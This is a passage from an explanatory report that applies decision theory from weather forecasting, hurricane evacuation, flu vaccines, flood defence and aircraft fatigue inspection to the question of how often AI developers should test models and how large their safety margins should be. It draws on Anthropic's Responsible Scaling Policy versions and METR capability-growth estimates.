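Jewson and colleagues tested their method on 2,760 summer days between 1989 and 2018. They compared it with always waiting, always deciding early, and applying the simple C/L rule to each forecast in turn. Their method did best overall, but applying the simple rule twice did better in some settings where late cancellation cost 50% or 60% of the full loss. They attributed most of this to noise, and in 10,000 synthetic cases no alternative did better than their method. Reapplying the simple rule at every update is still a reasonable fallback for someone who cannot estimate q and r.

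A forecast can become more accurate without becoming more useful. In the illustration, replacing a constant 25% forecast with the vague forecast improves the average Brier score from 0.1875 to 0.185, but saves nothing for a planner who pays 30 for late action. If late action cost 25, the same change would save 2.5 on average. Meteorologists measure usefulness with relative economic value, which *GenCast* describes as the gain over relying on long-run averages, divided by the gain from a perfect forecast. For the planner who pays 30, never acting costs 25 and a perfect forecast would reduce that to 7.5, saving 17.5. The sharp forecast saves 10, so its relative economic value is 10 ÷ 17.5, or 0.57, while the vague forecast's is zero.

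*Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) applies a related test to weather models. For each forecast, it picks the action with the lowest expected cost and compares that figure with the actual cost. It compares them separately for each forecast because averages can hide individual failures. A developer could record both costs in its forecast log to distinguish a miss that delayed essential safeguards from one that changed nothing.

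### Hurricane evacuation

Officials have to order an evacuation well before they know where a storm will land. Evacuation decisions typically need 48 to 72 hours of lead time, according to *What Is Six Hours Worth?*, which analyses US National Hurricane Center forecasts from 2014 to 2018. The storm's strength is even harder to predict than its track. *A Hurricane Decision Simulator for the U.S. Marine Corps Reserve Forces* (MacKenzie and Regnier, 2015) gives an average error of almost 14 knots for intensity forecasts 48 hours ahead, which is more than the difference between a weak category 2 hurricane and a category 3.

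*A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall* (Regnier and Harr, 2006) treats hurricane preparation as a series of choices between protecting and waiting. Planners had usually treated it as a single decision, made with the cost-loss rule. The paper uses historical tracks to model storm movement, with a storm's current state determining the chances of where it goes next.

To solve such a problem, the analyst works backwards. At the last moment when protection is still possible, waiting is no longer an option and the simple rule applies. One step earlier, the analyst compares the cost of protecting now with the average cost of making the best choice at that last moment. Repeating this gives the best choice for every storm position at every step. An earlier paper, Regnier and Harr's *Assessment of the Value of Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts*, uses steps of six hours, to match the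 forecast updates, and adjusts the rule for the chance to wait:

prepare if C < pL − value of waiting

In the numerical example, pL is 25 and the planner faces a cost of 20. With the sharp forecast, the value of waiting is 10, which lowers the right-hand side to 15, so the planner should wait. With the vague forecast, the value of waiting is zero and the right-hand side stays at 25, so the planner should act.

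For targets at Norfolk, Virginia, and Galveston, Texas, the 2006 model saved up to 8% compared with reapplying the simple rule at every update. This modest gain depends on how fast the cost of preparing rises. Most of the benefit evidently comes from reconsidering the decision at each forecast, even without calculating the next one's value.

The right moment to act also depends on how soon the forecast is likely to improve, which varies with where the storm is heading. Regnier and Harr, in *Information Forecasting for Hurricane Preparation*, describe two officials, one in Miami and one in Norfolk, who each face a category 3 hurricane due in 36 hours, with a 30% chance of hurricane-force winds. In Miami, the forecast is unlikely to improve much for at least 12 hours, so it could be right to order the evacuation at once. The official in Norfolk could be right to wait, because the storm may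 turn away and the forecast should therefore improve dramatically within six to 12 hours.

Regnier and Harr call this kind of estimate an "information forecast" because it predicts how good later forecasts will be. They also used it to estimate that, at 24 hours' notice, a policy that correctly identified 90% of the storms that hit would raise false alarms for 36% of all threatening storms in Norfolk and 48% in Miami. In all three cities they studied, cutting the preparation time hardly reduced false alarms as long as it stayed above about 40 hours.

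That last result probably reflects their model, which relied on past storm tracks and which they call very low in skill. *What Is Six Hours Worth?*, which uses real forecasts, finds that some places with lead times of 48 to 72 hours could cut their false alarm rate by more than 10% for every six hours they saved. According to the American Economic Association's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), 72-hour forecasts of a hurricane's track had become more accurate than 24-hour forecasts were 40 years earlier.

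The cost of a false alarm includes the evacuation, which comes to $1 million per mile of coast by an often-repeated estimate. It may also include lost trust, if people who left home for nothing refuse to leave the next time. An official who expects this loss of trust should add it to C. In the illustration, adding 5 to a cost of 20 raises the break-even probability from 20% to 25%.

A city can reduce false alarms by forecasting better or by evacuating faster. In *Roads or Radar*, Kim and Bickel ask which is the better use of limited money. AI developers can also improve their forecasts or act faster, but the second option is easy to overlook. In the January example, a developer that could install safeguards in one month instead of three could have waited until July 1 to start, instead of May 1. The training run was over by then, so the developer would not have had to rely on the forecast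 that turned out to be wrong.

### Choosing a flu vaccine

Flu viruses change from year to year, and manufacturers need months to produce a vaccine against the new ones. The World Health Organization therefore recommends strains twice a year, in February for the northern winter and in September for the southern one. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes its own selection early in the year so that doses are ready by autumn. INFORMS's *New Decision Model Seeks to Avert Flu Vaccine Mismatch of 2007-2008 Season* (2008) reports that two of the three vaccine strains for that season did not match the viruses spreading at its height.

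Kornish and Keeney (2008), in *Repeated Commit-or-Defer Decisions with a Deadline*, study whether the FDA should sometimes defer the choice. Deferring gives it a chance to learn more but leaves less time for production before the deadline. Unlike a late decision to evacuate for a hurricane, a late vaccine decision still provides some protection, but for fewer people.

Suppose choosing a strain in February yields 100 million doses with a 60% chance of a match, while choosing a month later yields 80 million doses. The February choice gives 60 million matching doses on average, so waiting is better if the later choice has more than a 75% chance of a match. At 80% it would give 64 million, and at 70% only 56 million. This calculation treats a mismatched dose as worthless. If it still gives partial protection, February becomes somewhat more favourable.

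Kornish said when INFORMS announced the study that some of the right vaccine may be better than a lot of the wrong one. She and Keeney also questioned the rule that a vaccine must contain exactly one strain from each of three categories. If experts agreed on two strains but were split between two candidates for the third, the FDA could include both, for a total of four strains. A developer that can't tell which of two dangerous abilities will appear first could likewise prepare for both, if it has the resources, instead of relying on a forecast.

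Deferring is harder to defend in public than this arithmetic suggests. Kornish and Keeney acknowledge that officials may wait, learn nothing and then choose the strain they would have chosen anyway, after losing weeks of production. That will look like indecision, even though waiting could still have been right for the same reason that raising a false alarm can be right.

A new strain also brings a production risk. *The Optimal Composition of Influenza Vaccines Subject to Random Production Yields* compares keeping last year's strain with switching to a new one. Manufacturers can better predict how much of the old vaccine they can make, so the evidence needed to switch differs from the evidence needed to stay. The evidence needed also does not rise or fall steadily as the deadline approaches. AI developers face a similar choice between a safeguard they have used before and a new one that fits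 the danger better but might not work in time.

Vaccine manufacturers guess in January which strains the government will pick and begin production, then restart any part they guessed wrong, according to Infection Control Today. They risk wasting some work to gain a few weeks. This makes sense when the time gained is worth more than the work at risk, as it might be for a developer that drafts safeguards before its tests are complete.

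The February decision date depends on how long vaccine production takes, so it should move later if production speeds up. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) identified seasons in which the dominant virus was still becoming more common after the February decision, and examined what officials might have gained by choosing later. They note that newer methods, which do not grow the virus in eggs, could change the timetable. Similarly, a developer that fixed a review date years ago, when its safeguards took longer to build, should check whether the date still makes sense.

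### Flood defence and adaptive pathways

A sea wall can take decades to plan and build, and nobody knows how fast the sea will rise over its lifetime. Building only for the average case may leave a city exposed, but it may waste a great deal of money to build for the worst case at once. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, set out a method for making decisions under such deep uncertainty. A planner takes some actions now, lays out a sequence of later ones, and chooses signposts to monitor to judge when to move on to the next action. The paper's example is a water plan for the Rhine Delta in the Netherlands.

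The plan depends on the conditions under which each measure stops working. In an example from MEDIATION's *Technical Policy Briefing Notes*, the options are to raise dikes, broaden them or retreat from the coast. Each works up to a certain sea-level rise, after which the planner must switch to another. The planner can estimate fairly precisely how much rise a dike can withstand, even when the date of that rise is very uncertain. MEDIATION therefore recommends giving the date as a range.

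The planner then works back from that date:

decision date = expected threshold date − lead time

England's Environment Agency follows this approach in the Thames Estuary 2100 plan for managing tidal flood defences for London and the estuary. The agency monitors conditions, reviews the plan at set intervals and can bring decisions forward or delay them.

Suppose a barrier can cope with another 40 centimetres of sea-level rise and would take 20 years to replace (both numbers are invented).

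| | Original plan | Review after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of rise | 5 mm a year (assumed) | 8 mm a year (measured) |
| Rise the barrier can still take | 40 cm | 32 cm |
| Threshold date | Year 80 | Year 50 |
| Decision date | Year 60 | Year 30 |

The forecast was badly wrong and the decision date moved by 30 years, but the planners still have 20 years to decide. They found the error in time because they reviewed the plan long before the decision was due.

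The planners also need to consider the range of possible rates, because the central estimate alone doesn't show how early the decision might be due. Suppose that at the same review, they think the future rate could be anywhere from 6 to 12 millimetres a year. The decision is then due between seven and 33 years later. If the next review is ten years away, the decision could be due before it, so the planners must either decide now or bring that review forward.

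The same calculation shows that the developer in the January example had little time to spare. Its original forecast put the capability threshold in the following January, so with a three-month lead time the decision date was October. A checkpoint test in April would have revealed the true pace and moved the threshold date to July. The decision date would then have been April, six months earlier than planned and in the same month as the test.

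Small early steps can keep a later choice open. For example, a city can reserve the land behind a dike so that it can broaden the dike later, which may be impossible once people have built there. In the cost-loss illustration, suppose it will be too late to act when the next forecast arrives. Even the sharp forecast is then useless, and waiting costs 25. If the planner can pay 3 now to be able to act late for 30, waiting for the sharp forecast costs 18 in total, which is less than the 20 for acting now. A developer might spend the 3 on booking outside evaluators or agreeing their access terms before anyone knows whether the tests will be needed.

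### What carries over to AI

Developers and regulators can use the cost-loss rule, the comparison with waiting and the decision-date formula unchanged, but the inputs are harder to obtain than in weather forecasting. Jewson and colleagues calibrated their forecasts on 920 summer days, then tested the method on 2,760 more. Weather forecasters can check a forecast against the outcome every day, while a frontier developer has only a few major models a year to learn from.

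Hurricane forecasts also improve, on average, as the storm gets closer, but an AI forecast may not improve at all in a month when nobody tests anything. It improves in steps, when a small trial run finishes, evaluators test a checkpoint or the finished model is ready. An information forecast for AI is therefore partly a list of planned tests, and the developer can change it by moving a test to an earlier date. A regulator that agrees to wait should check that a specific test is planned and ask how much it is likely to reduce the forecast error.

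Unlike storms, people who build and use AI react to forecasts. If a developer announces that its next model will probably cross a dangerous threshold in June, rivals may speed up, governments may intervene and the developer itself may slow down, and these reactions can make the forecast wrong.

This also makes AI decisions harder to score afterwards. After an official evacuates a city, everyone can see whether the hurricane arrived, but when a developer adds safeguards and nothing bad happens, it may not know whether the safeguards prevented an attack or nobody tried one. The developer can record whether the model crossed the capability threshold, but it often can't tell how much loss the safeguards prevented.

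The rule also assumes that whoever pays for protection bears the loss. A developer pays for safeguards and delays, but much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. In the illustration, protection costs 20 and the total loss is 100, so the break-even probability is 20%. If the developer would bear only 25 of that loss, it would save money by waiting until the probability reached 80%. Even with an excellent forecast, it would act too late for everyone else. Liability or a legal duty to act at a stated probability might fix this.

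According to *Predictability and economic value*, the cost-loss model also assumes that people can quantify the consequences and that they care only about the long-run average cost. Both assumptions are reasonable for a highways department that decides every winter night whether to grit the roads, but much less so for a catastrophe that could happen once and leave no later decisions to average over.

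Very large losses also make the break-even probability too low for a forecaster to verify. If the loss is 10,000 times the cost of protection, the developer should act once the probability reaches 0.01%. If a forecaster gave that figure for a danger with a true probability of 1%, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no event in 100 independent forecasts, and no developer has a record that long. The developer would need other grounds for waiting, such as tests showing that the model lacks an ability the attack would require.

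## Setting the evaluation interval and the safety margin

A test that shows a model lacks a dangerous ability is reassuring only until the developer's models improve. The developer therefore has to decide how soon to test again, and how far below the capability threshold to set the alert level. Aircraft engineers face a similar decision with metal fatigue, because they expect cracks to appear and have to find them before a part breaks.

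### How aircraft engineers choose an interval

Repeated stress opens tiny cracks in metal, and they grow as the aircraft keeps flying. At first a crack is too small for inspectors to find. Eventually it is so large that the part could fail under loads it must be able to withstand. The FAA's *AC 91-82A* (2011), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, bases the inspection interval on L, the time a crack takes to grow from detectable to critical:

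inspection interval = L ÷ K, where K is at least 2

For example, if L is 12,000 flights and K is 2, the airline inspects the part every 6,000 flights. Even if a crack becomes detectable just after one inspection, inspectors get two chances to find it. If each inspection finds 90% of such cracks and the misses are independent, both inspections will miss 1% of them.

Manufacturers may use a simple analysis with cautious assumptions, or do a more detailed one to justify a longer interval. An AI regulator could similarly ask for more evidence from a developer that wants to test less often.

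An interval can also become too long as the aircraft ages. Some structures have a second part that carries the load if the first one breaks. The second part wears too, so it will fail sooner if the first breaks late in the aircraft's life. The FAA therefore limits how long an interval that relies on the second part stays valid. AFGROW's *Required Periods Of Safe Damage Growth*, from a design handbook, adds that a structure must survive longer than the planned interval, because analysis and laboratory tests may not capture everything that affects cracks in service.

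A good interval doesn't help if inspectors miss the damage. According to accident investigators' findings quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, the upper part of an Aloha Airlines fuselage separated after the airline's maintenance programme did not detect fatigue damage or failed bonding. The investigators also faulted the FAA for not properly evaluating the programme.

An AI developer may want to keep training while it builds safeguards, so its safety margin also has to cover the time it takes to build them. An airline doesn't need this extra margin because it can ground an aircraft when it finds a dangerous crack, and the crack stops growing while engineers repair it.

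### The margin rule

Suppose a developer tests every six months, takes one month to run the tests and report the results, and needs three months to put safeguards in place. In the worst case, its models pass the alert level the day after a round of tests. The next round starts six months later, the results arrive after seven months, and the safeguards are ready after ten. The models may improve throughout those ten months, and they must still be below the capability threshold at the end. The developer therefore needs:

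safety margin in doublings ≥ (evaluation interval + time to test and report + lead time) ÷ shortest plausible doubling time + measurement error

Dividing by the shortest plausible doubling time is the same as multiplying by the fastest plausible growth rate. The next table, also illustrative, applies the rule to a capability threshold of 160 hours and leaves out measurement error for now. It uses METR's longest and shortest estimates of the doubling time, with four months as a middle case.

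| Doubling time | Growth over ten months (testing every six months) | Alert level | Growth over seven months (testing every three months) | Alert level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 2.9-fold | 55 hours | 2.1-fold | 75 hours |
| Four months | 5.7-fold | 28 hours | 3.4-fold | 48 hours |
| 89 days | 10.7-fold | 15 hours | 5.3-fold | 30 hours |

At the fastest pace, testing every three months instead of six halves the necessary margin and doubles the alert level. Cutting three months from the time needed for safeguards would have the same effect. The developer should therefore save time wherever it is easiest, for example by building part of a safeguard in advance or preparing the test equipment before a model is ready.

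A developer willing to pause training whenever a model passes the alert level can leave the lead time out of its safety margin, because the model stops improving while staff build safeguards. In the illustration, the developer would need a margin for seven months even if it tested only every six months. This works only if the developer actually pauses and also stops improving the tools that make its existing models more capable.

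Under this rule, the developer in the January example should have set its alert level at five hours instead of ten. Its capability threshold was 16 hours, and horizons were doubling every three months. With monthly checkpoint tests, one month for results and three for safeguards, it needed a margin for five months of growth, which is 3.2-fold. Its best model was at four hours in January, so if growth was smooth, it would have passed five hours by the end of that month. Even in the worst case, the safeguards would have been ready at the end of June, just before the July model reached 16 hours.

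The measurement error that matters is how far a model's true ability could exceed its score, and it can add more to the margin than growth does. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* treats test results as a lower bound on what AI systems can do, so a developer should expect tests to understate ability more than they overstate it. The top of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was 2.5 doublings above its 12-hour estimate. Adding that to the 3.4 doublings of growth over ten months at the fastest pace gives a 59-fold margin. The alert level for a 160-hour threshold would then be 2.7 hours, and Opus 4.6 scored more than four times that.

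Adding one extreme to another is very cautious because the two will rarely occur together. A developer that finds the result unworkable could improve its tests instead of choosing a smaller margin. Halving the measurement error, expressed in doublings, would raise the alert level from 2.7 hours to about six.

To estimate the shortest plausible doubling time, the developer can start with the capability in its forecast log that arrived furthest ahead of its forecast, then consider what could make the next one arrive even further ahead. A margin that covers only average growth will be too small about half the time.

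Like an airline, a developer may want a second chance to detect an ability that one round of tests misses. The margin must then cover two test intervals instead of one. With tests every three months, the margin is six months plus the same one month for results and three for safeguards, or ten months in total. A developer that tests every six months and assumes it will never miss anything needs the same margin. The second round helps little, though, if it uses the same inadequate prompts as the first.

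### The square-root interval

The margin rule works with any interval, so the developer still has to choose one. Hiroshima University's *When should a product under warranty be inspected?* describes the trade-off for a production line that gradually drifts out of adjustment. Each inspection stops the line, but waiting longer between inspections leads to more defective products. The total cost is high for very short and very long intervals, and lowest in between.

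For a developer, let T be the interval in years and c the cost of one round of tests. Let r be the number of times a year that its models cross into dangerous ability, and d the harm per year while a crossing goes undetected. Testing then costs c/T a year. If a crossing is equally likely at any time between two rounds, it goes undetected for half an interval on average, as *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* finds for inspections in general. The developer can add the two costs:

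yearly cost = c ÷ T + r × d × T ÷ 2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives the best interval:

T = √(2c ÷ (r × d))

Suppose a round of tests costs $2 million, a crossing happens once every two years, and an undetected crossing does $100 million of harm a year. The best interval is then √(4/50) = 0.28 years, or 3.4 months.

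Because the interval depends on the square root of r, if the developer's estimate of r is wrong by a factor of four, the interval is wrong by only a factor of two. The next table shows the cost of continuing to test every 3.4 months if r differs from that estimate.

| True number of crossings a year | Best interval | Yearly cost at the best interval | Yearly cost when testing every 3.4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
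| 0.125 | 6.8 months | $7.1 million | $8.8 million |
| 0.5 | 3.4 months | $14.1 million | $14.1 million |
| 2 | 1.7 months | $28.3 million | $35.4 million |

In both of the wrong cases, the developer pays 25% more than it needed to.

A mistake about the growth rate does much more damage to the safety margin than to the evaluation interval. A developer that allows for ten months of growth at a 196-day doubling time has a margin of 1.6 doublings. If the true doubling time is 89 days, models use up that margin in four and a half months, and in the worst case the safeguards are five and a half months late. If faster growth also makes crossings 2.2 times as frequent, the developer's chosen interval costs only about 8% more than the best one. A developer with little time for forecasting should therefore use it to estimate the fastest plausible growth rate and accept a rough estimate of r.

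Errors in d affect the best interval just as little, but estimates of d may be off by more than a factor of 100. If an undetected crossing did $10 billion of harm a year instead of $100 million, the best interval would fall from 3.4 months to ten days. A developer whose full tests take a month can't keep to that schedule. It could run cheap automated tests every ten days and save the full round for models that do unexpectedly well on them, or avoid relying on tests alone.

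The formula also leaves out harm that continues after the tests begin. In the original illustration, if the results take one month and safeguards another three, the harm during those four months adds about $17 million a year. This does not change the best interval, but it is more than the cost of testing and late detection combined. The developer would gain more by responding faster than by testing more often.

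These figures apply to a developer with no safety margin, because they count harm from the day of the crossing. With an adequate margin, the safeguards are ready in time, but a long interval means the developer has to set a lower alert level and so start work earlier on safeguards that it may not need.

Tests can also miss a crossing. If each round has only a 50% chance of catching it, and the misses are independent, the average undetected time rises from half an interval to one and a half intervals. The best interval in the illustration then falls from 3.4 months to two. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives exact schedules for inspections that take time and can fail. *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* adds the possibility that a failure eventually becomes apparent without an inspection, which would make a long interval less harmful. That might apply to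 an ability that ordinary users notice and report, but attackers have strong reason to keep quiet.

*A Note on Computing Periodic Inspection Policies* explains that finding the exact best interval requires knowing how failure times are distributed, then tests simpler approximations. AI developers don't know that distribution, so they should round 3.4 months to three and not worry about the difference.

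### When capability does not grow smoothly

The margin rule assumes steady growth, but a developer's best model may stay much the same for months until a new one replaces it. For example, with the table's 15-hour alert level, the best model might have a time horizon of 14 hours. If the next model's time horizon is 12 times as long, it reaches 168 hours and passes both the alert level and the capability threshold before anyone tests it. The margin must therefore be at least as large as the biggest plausible jump between two tested models, plus any growth the developer allows while it responds. Testing checkpoints during training makes the jumps smaller.

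Better prompts and tools can raise the ability of a model that the developer has already tested. If a released model had a horizon of ten hours, a new tool that extended it by 60% would take it past the 15-hour alert level. The developer must therefore keep testing models after release. Published weights need a larger margin because the developer cannot recall them. Before publishing, the developer would have to allow for every improvement that anyone might make for as long as people use the model.

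The threshold may also not be on the scale that the tests measure. Engineers can calculate the length at which a crack becomes critical, and inspectors can measure the crack's length, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, April 2025) notes that AI capability thresholds can be fairly abstract. Evaluators use stand-in tasks, partly because testing the whole dangerous activity could be unethical or too expensive. A wider margin on those tasks does not correct an error in how their scores are linked to the dangerous capability.

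A developer can reduce this problem with human uplift trials, which measure how well people carry out a difficult or dangerous task with a model's help. The developer can also set an alert level on each of several tests and respond when a model exceeds any of these levels. That will cause more false alarms, but a model would have to stay below every alert level to reach the threshold unnoticed.

Growth can also speed up while the developer is responding. In aircraft, one crack can change how fast another grows. An advisory report to the FAA (2023) recommended defining this effect, but its working group could not agree on adding guidance about inspection intervals. The FAA and four airlines supported adding it, while Airbus, Boeing and other manufacturers opposed it, partly because they considered intervals a general issue outside the group's task. Something similar happens in AI when models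 help researchers build better models. A developer that expects this should use the growth rate it fears at the end of the ten months, even if growth is slower today.

Aircraft engineers also recognise that they cannot always rely on inspection. In widespread fatigue damage, cracks develop at many points in a structure and are at first too small for inspectors to find reliably. The FAA's *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (2011) does not let manufacturers rely on inspections alone for structures prone to this damage. They must set a limit on the aircraft's operating life and show that the damage is unlikely before then, if necessary by having parts replaced or modified.

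Until the manufacturer has finished its fatigue tests and the FAA has approved an operating limit, no aircraft may fly more than half as many flight cycles as the test structure has completed. A developer could adapt this rule for AI agents. If evaluators had tested an agent on unattended runs of up to 20 hours, the developer could limit runs to ten hours in normal use and raise the limit as the tests got longer. This would not require a forecast of when the agent will become dangerous, but it would not stop an attack that takes less than ten hours.

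### The sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic (2023) tried to account for jumps in capability and better tools in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in September 2023. It committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training runs, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. It meant the tests to give warning early enough to leave a safety buffer of a sixfold increase in effective compute.

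Anthropic made the buffer larger than the testing interval so that training could continue while evaluators worked. If a training run proceeded at a steady pace and reached four times the previous model's effective compute after four months, it would reach six times after six months. If the previous model was just below the alert level, the evaluators would have two months to finish their tests before the new model used up the buffer.

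Anthropic promised to pause training if safeguards were not ready, so the buffer did not have to cover the time needed to build them. It also did not include a separate allowance for measurement error. In the illustration, tests that took the full two months would leave no margin. Anthropic expected that more dangerous models might need tests at every doubling of effective compute, or a larger buffer.

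Checking that the buffer was sixfold would have been hard because Anthropic defined effective compute only roughly and planned to track it through general performance measures, such as how well a model predicts unseen text. Those measures can improve smoothly while a particular dangerous ability appears suddenly.

A direct check would also require a model that had reached the dangerous level, which the policy aimed to prevent. Anthropic wrote only that it had "aimed" for a sixfold buffer. If a model set off the alarm but turned out to be far from dangerous, the company would design new tests. If the buffer was too small, the company might find out only after a model had crossed the threshold. It would then lock down the weights, consider deleting them and revise the policy.

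A developer could get some earlier evidence by trying the method on harmless abilities. It might pick a set of programming tasks, call 20% success the alert level and 60% the threshold, and test a series of models of different sizes. If going from 20% to 60% took five times as much effective compute for some kinds of task and twice as much for others, a sixfold buffer would look reasonable. If it often took twenty times as much, the developer would know that its buffer could be far larger or smaller than it intended, depending on where it set the alert level. Neither result would prove anything about biological weapons, but if the method failed on programming, it would be hard to trust for biological weapons.

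Anthropic also tried to allow for abilities that its tests might not reveal. It counted a model as dangerous if extra training and better tools could make it so for less than 1% of the cost of the original training. If a released model later proved more capable than the tests showed, Anthropic promised to stop offering it to new customers and look for serious risks among existing ones. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a commentary on the 2024 revision, considered the new version slightly worse on this point.

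The 2023 policy is no longer in force. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect in July 2026 and is organised around risk reports and a safety roadmap. Buffers remain difficult to check at other developers too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes Google DeepMind as saying that it may test more often, or move its alert level, if progress makes its safety buffer inadequate. The review found no description of the buffer's size or of what determined how often tests were run.

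*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that developers set buffers in effective compute or in months. A buffer in months is easier to understand, but it depends on a forecast of growth. A six-month buffer based on a doubling time of 196 days lasts less than three months if the doubling time is 89 days.

A developer could make its safety margin checkable by publishing the evaluation interval, the time it needs for tests and for safeguards, the fastest capability growth it plans for, and its allowance for measurement error. Anyone could then recalculate the margin and check whether the alert level was low enough. If the safeguards still came too late, these figures would help an auditor find which assumption was wrong.

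## Choosing between fixed dates and triggers for evaluations

A developer that has chosen its evaluation interval and safety margin still has to decide what starts each round of tests. It can test on fixed dates or when a trigger occurs, such as a certain amount of growth in effective compute. Both methods can produce the same schedule if the developer's growth forecast is right, but the schedules will differ if it is wrong.

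A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) supplies useful numbers for comparing them. In its example of a baseline year, training computation grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double that rate of progress, two such years would fit into one and effective compute would grow about 81-fold. The time between triggers is:

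months between triggers = 12 × log(growth that sets off a test) ÷ log(yearly growth)

The next, illustrative table compares testing every six months with testing at every fourfold increase, at Anthropic's two rates and two in between.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Growth between tests six months apart | Time between fourfold triggers | Interval if whichever comes first starts a test |
|---|---|---|---|
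| 9-fold | 3-fold | 7.6 months | 6 months |
| 15-fold | 3.9-fold | 6.1 months | 6 months |
| 30-fold | 5.5-fold | 4.9 months | 4.9 months |
| 81-fold | 9-fold | 3.8 months | 3.8 months |

Suppose a developer plans for the baseline year and gets the fast one. With fixed dates, its models grow ninefold between tests instead of threefold, which reduces safety because the developer planned no margin for the extra growth. With the trigger, growth between tests stays at fourfold, but staff have to run a full round of tests every 3.8 months instead of every 7.6.

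### What fixed dates are good for

Anyone can tell when a developer has missed a fixed date. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month limit. The delay made no practical difference, but the company could state the breach exactly because it had promised a date. A developer that misses a loosely worded trigger can argue that the trigger never occurred.

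Fixed dates also catch problems that nobody thought to define as a trigger. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed that contractors had used its models without bioweapon filters for eleven months. The problem was unrelated to effective compute or the release of a new model. In August, Anthropic also downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in its February risk report. A full review is therefore worth repeating even when nothing seems to have changed, because the previous one may have missed something.

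With a fixed date, staff can also book outside experts, reserve computing time and finish building a new test before they need it. A trigger may occur in the same week as a product launch, when the people who understand the model are busiest.

The drawback of fixed dates is that people start to focus on meeting the deadline. When Anthropic lengthened its evaluation interval from three months to six in October 2024, it said the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. Some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers, and tests without these techniques can miss dangerous abilities.

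That is a good reason for a longer interval, but a longer interval needs a wider margin. At METR's fastest estimate, three more months allow about one more doubling of the time horizon. Yet in the same revision, Anthropic dropped its requirement for a sixfold buffer. It had found that its evaluations in one area were not designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting both problems, but it lengthened the gap between tests while replacing the buffer meant to cover that gap with informal estimates.

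### What triggers are good for

Capability grows unevenly through the year. Suppose a training run lasts four months and ends with 16 times the effective compute of the last model tested. If the run proceeds at a steady pace, it matches the old model after about a week and reaches four times its effective compute after one month. A test triggered by a fourfold increase would happen at that point. If tests were instead scheduled every three months from the start of the run, the first would happen when the model had already reached twelve times the old model's effective compute.

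A trigger also saves work when little has changed. If a developer spends half a year improving its products without training a larger model, a full round of scheduled tests mostly repeats the previous results, and the evaluators could have spent that time on better tests.

A trigger depends on what the developer chooses to measure, and that measure can miss faster gains in capability. METR's investigation of Anthropic found that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast as before. The Indian Express quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. A trigger based on raw training compute would have prompted evaluations no more often than before, even as the models improved faster. Effective compute also accounts for better algorithms, so in principle it should work better, but Anthropic has called measuring it an open research question.

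It is also safer to compare each new model with the last one that went through full testing, as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) did, than with its immediate predecessor. Suppose a developer fully tests a model and then releases three more, each with 1.7 times the effective compute of the one before. None of them would reach a fourfold trigger when compared with its immediate predecessor, even though the third has 4.9 times the effective compute of the last fully tested model.

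A trigger works only if somebody notices that it has occurred and admits it. The developer usually does the measuring, often on models that outsiders don't know exist. A developer under pressure to release may not check carefully, and it can interpret a phrase like "significantly more capable" in its own favor. Triggers are harder to dispute when they are events that leave a dated record, such as the end of a training run, the first day employees use a model, or the day customers get access.

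In November 2026, Anthropic adopted an event-based rule. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Nobody has to judge how capable the model is before the wait begins. Two weeks may be enough for some tests, but a full round can take a month.

### Whichever comes first

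A developer can combine the two methods by testing on a set date or at a trigger, whichever comes first. The trigger brings the test forward when a model improves quickly, and the date ensures that a test happens even if nobody notices the trigger. In the table, tests under the combined rule are never more than six months apart, and growth between them never exceeds fourfold.

The trigger and the clock have to come due at about the same time, or one of them will have little effect. A trigger set at a fourfold increase in effective compute coincides with a six-month clock when effective compute grows 16-fold a year. Anthropic's first policy paired the fourfold trigger with a three-month clock. With steady growth, the clock would come first unless effective compute grew more than 256-fold a year, so the trigger would matter only for sudden jumps, such as a large training run. Anthropic later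 changed the clock to six months, so the trigger could matter in an ordinary year too.

A rule that combines fixed dates and triggers can still require more tests than staff can do well. Quick automated tests at each trigger would reduce the load, but if they miss a dangerous ability, the developer may not look closely until the next fixed date.

### How Anthropic's rules changed

Anthropic used a two-stage process in 2025. Under version 2.2 of its policy, staff first assessed whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through comprehensive testing. That meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and other techniques. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing, though the executive responsible for the policy could still order comprehensive testing.

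Anthropic wanted to trigger testing after a certain amount of improvement in tools, prompts and fine-tuning, but had no way to measure that amount, so it used a six-month interval instead. A fixed interval works as a substitute only while improvement keeps its usual pace.

Three other features dealt with uncertainty. Anthropic aimed to finish the tests and reach a decision within about a month after a model became notably more capable. If a model was just below a capability threshold, the responsible executive could allow less than another fourfold increase before safeguards were in place, which shortened the interval when the danger was closest. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it. An inconclusive test therefore led to stronger safeguards and a further check to confirm that the model did not need even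 stronger ones.

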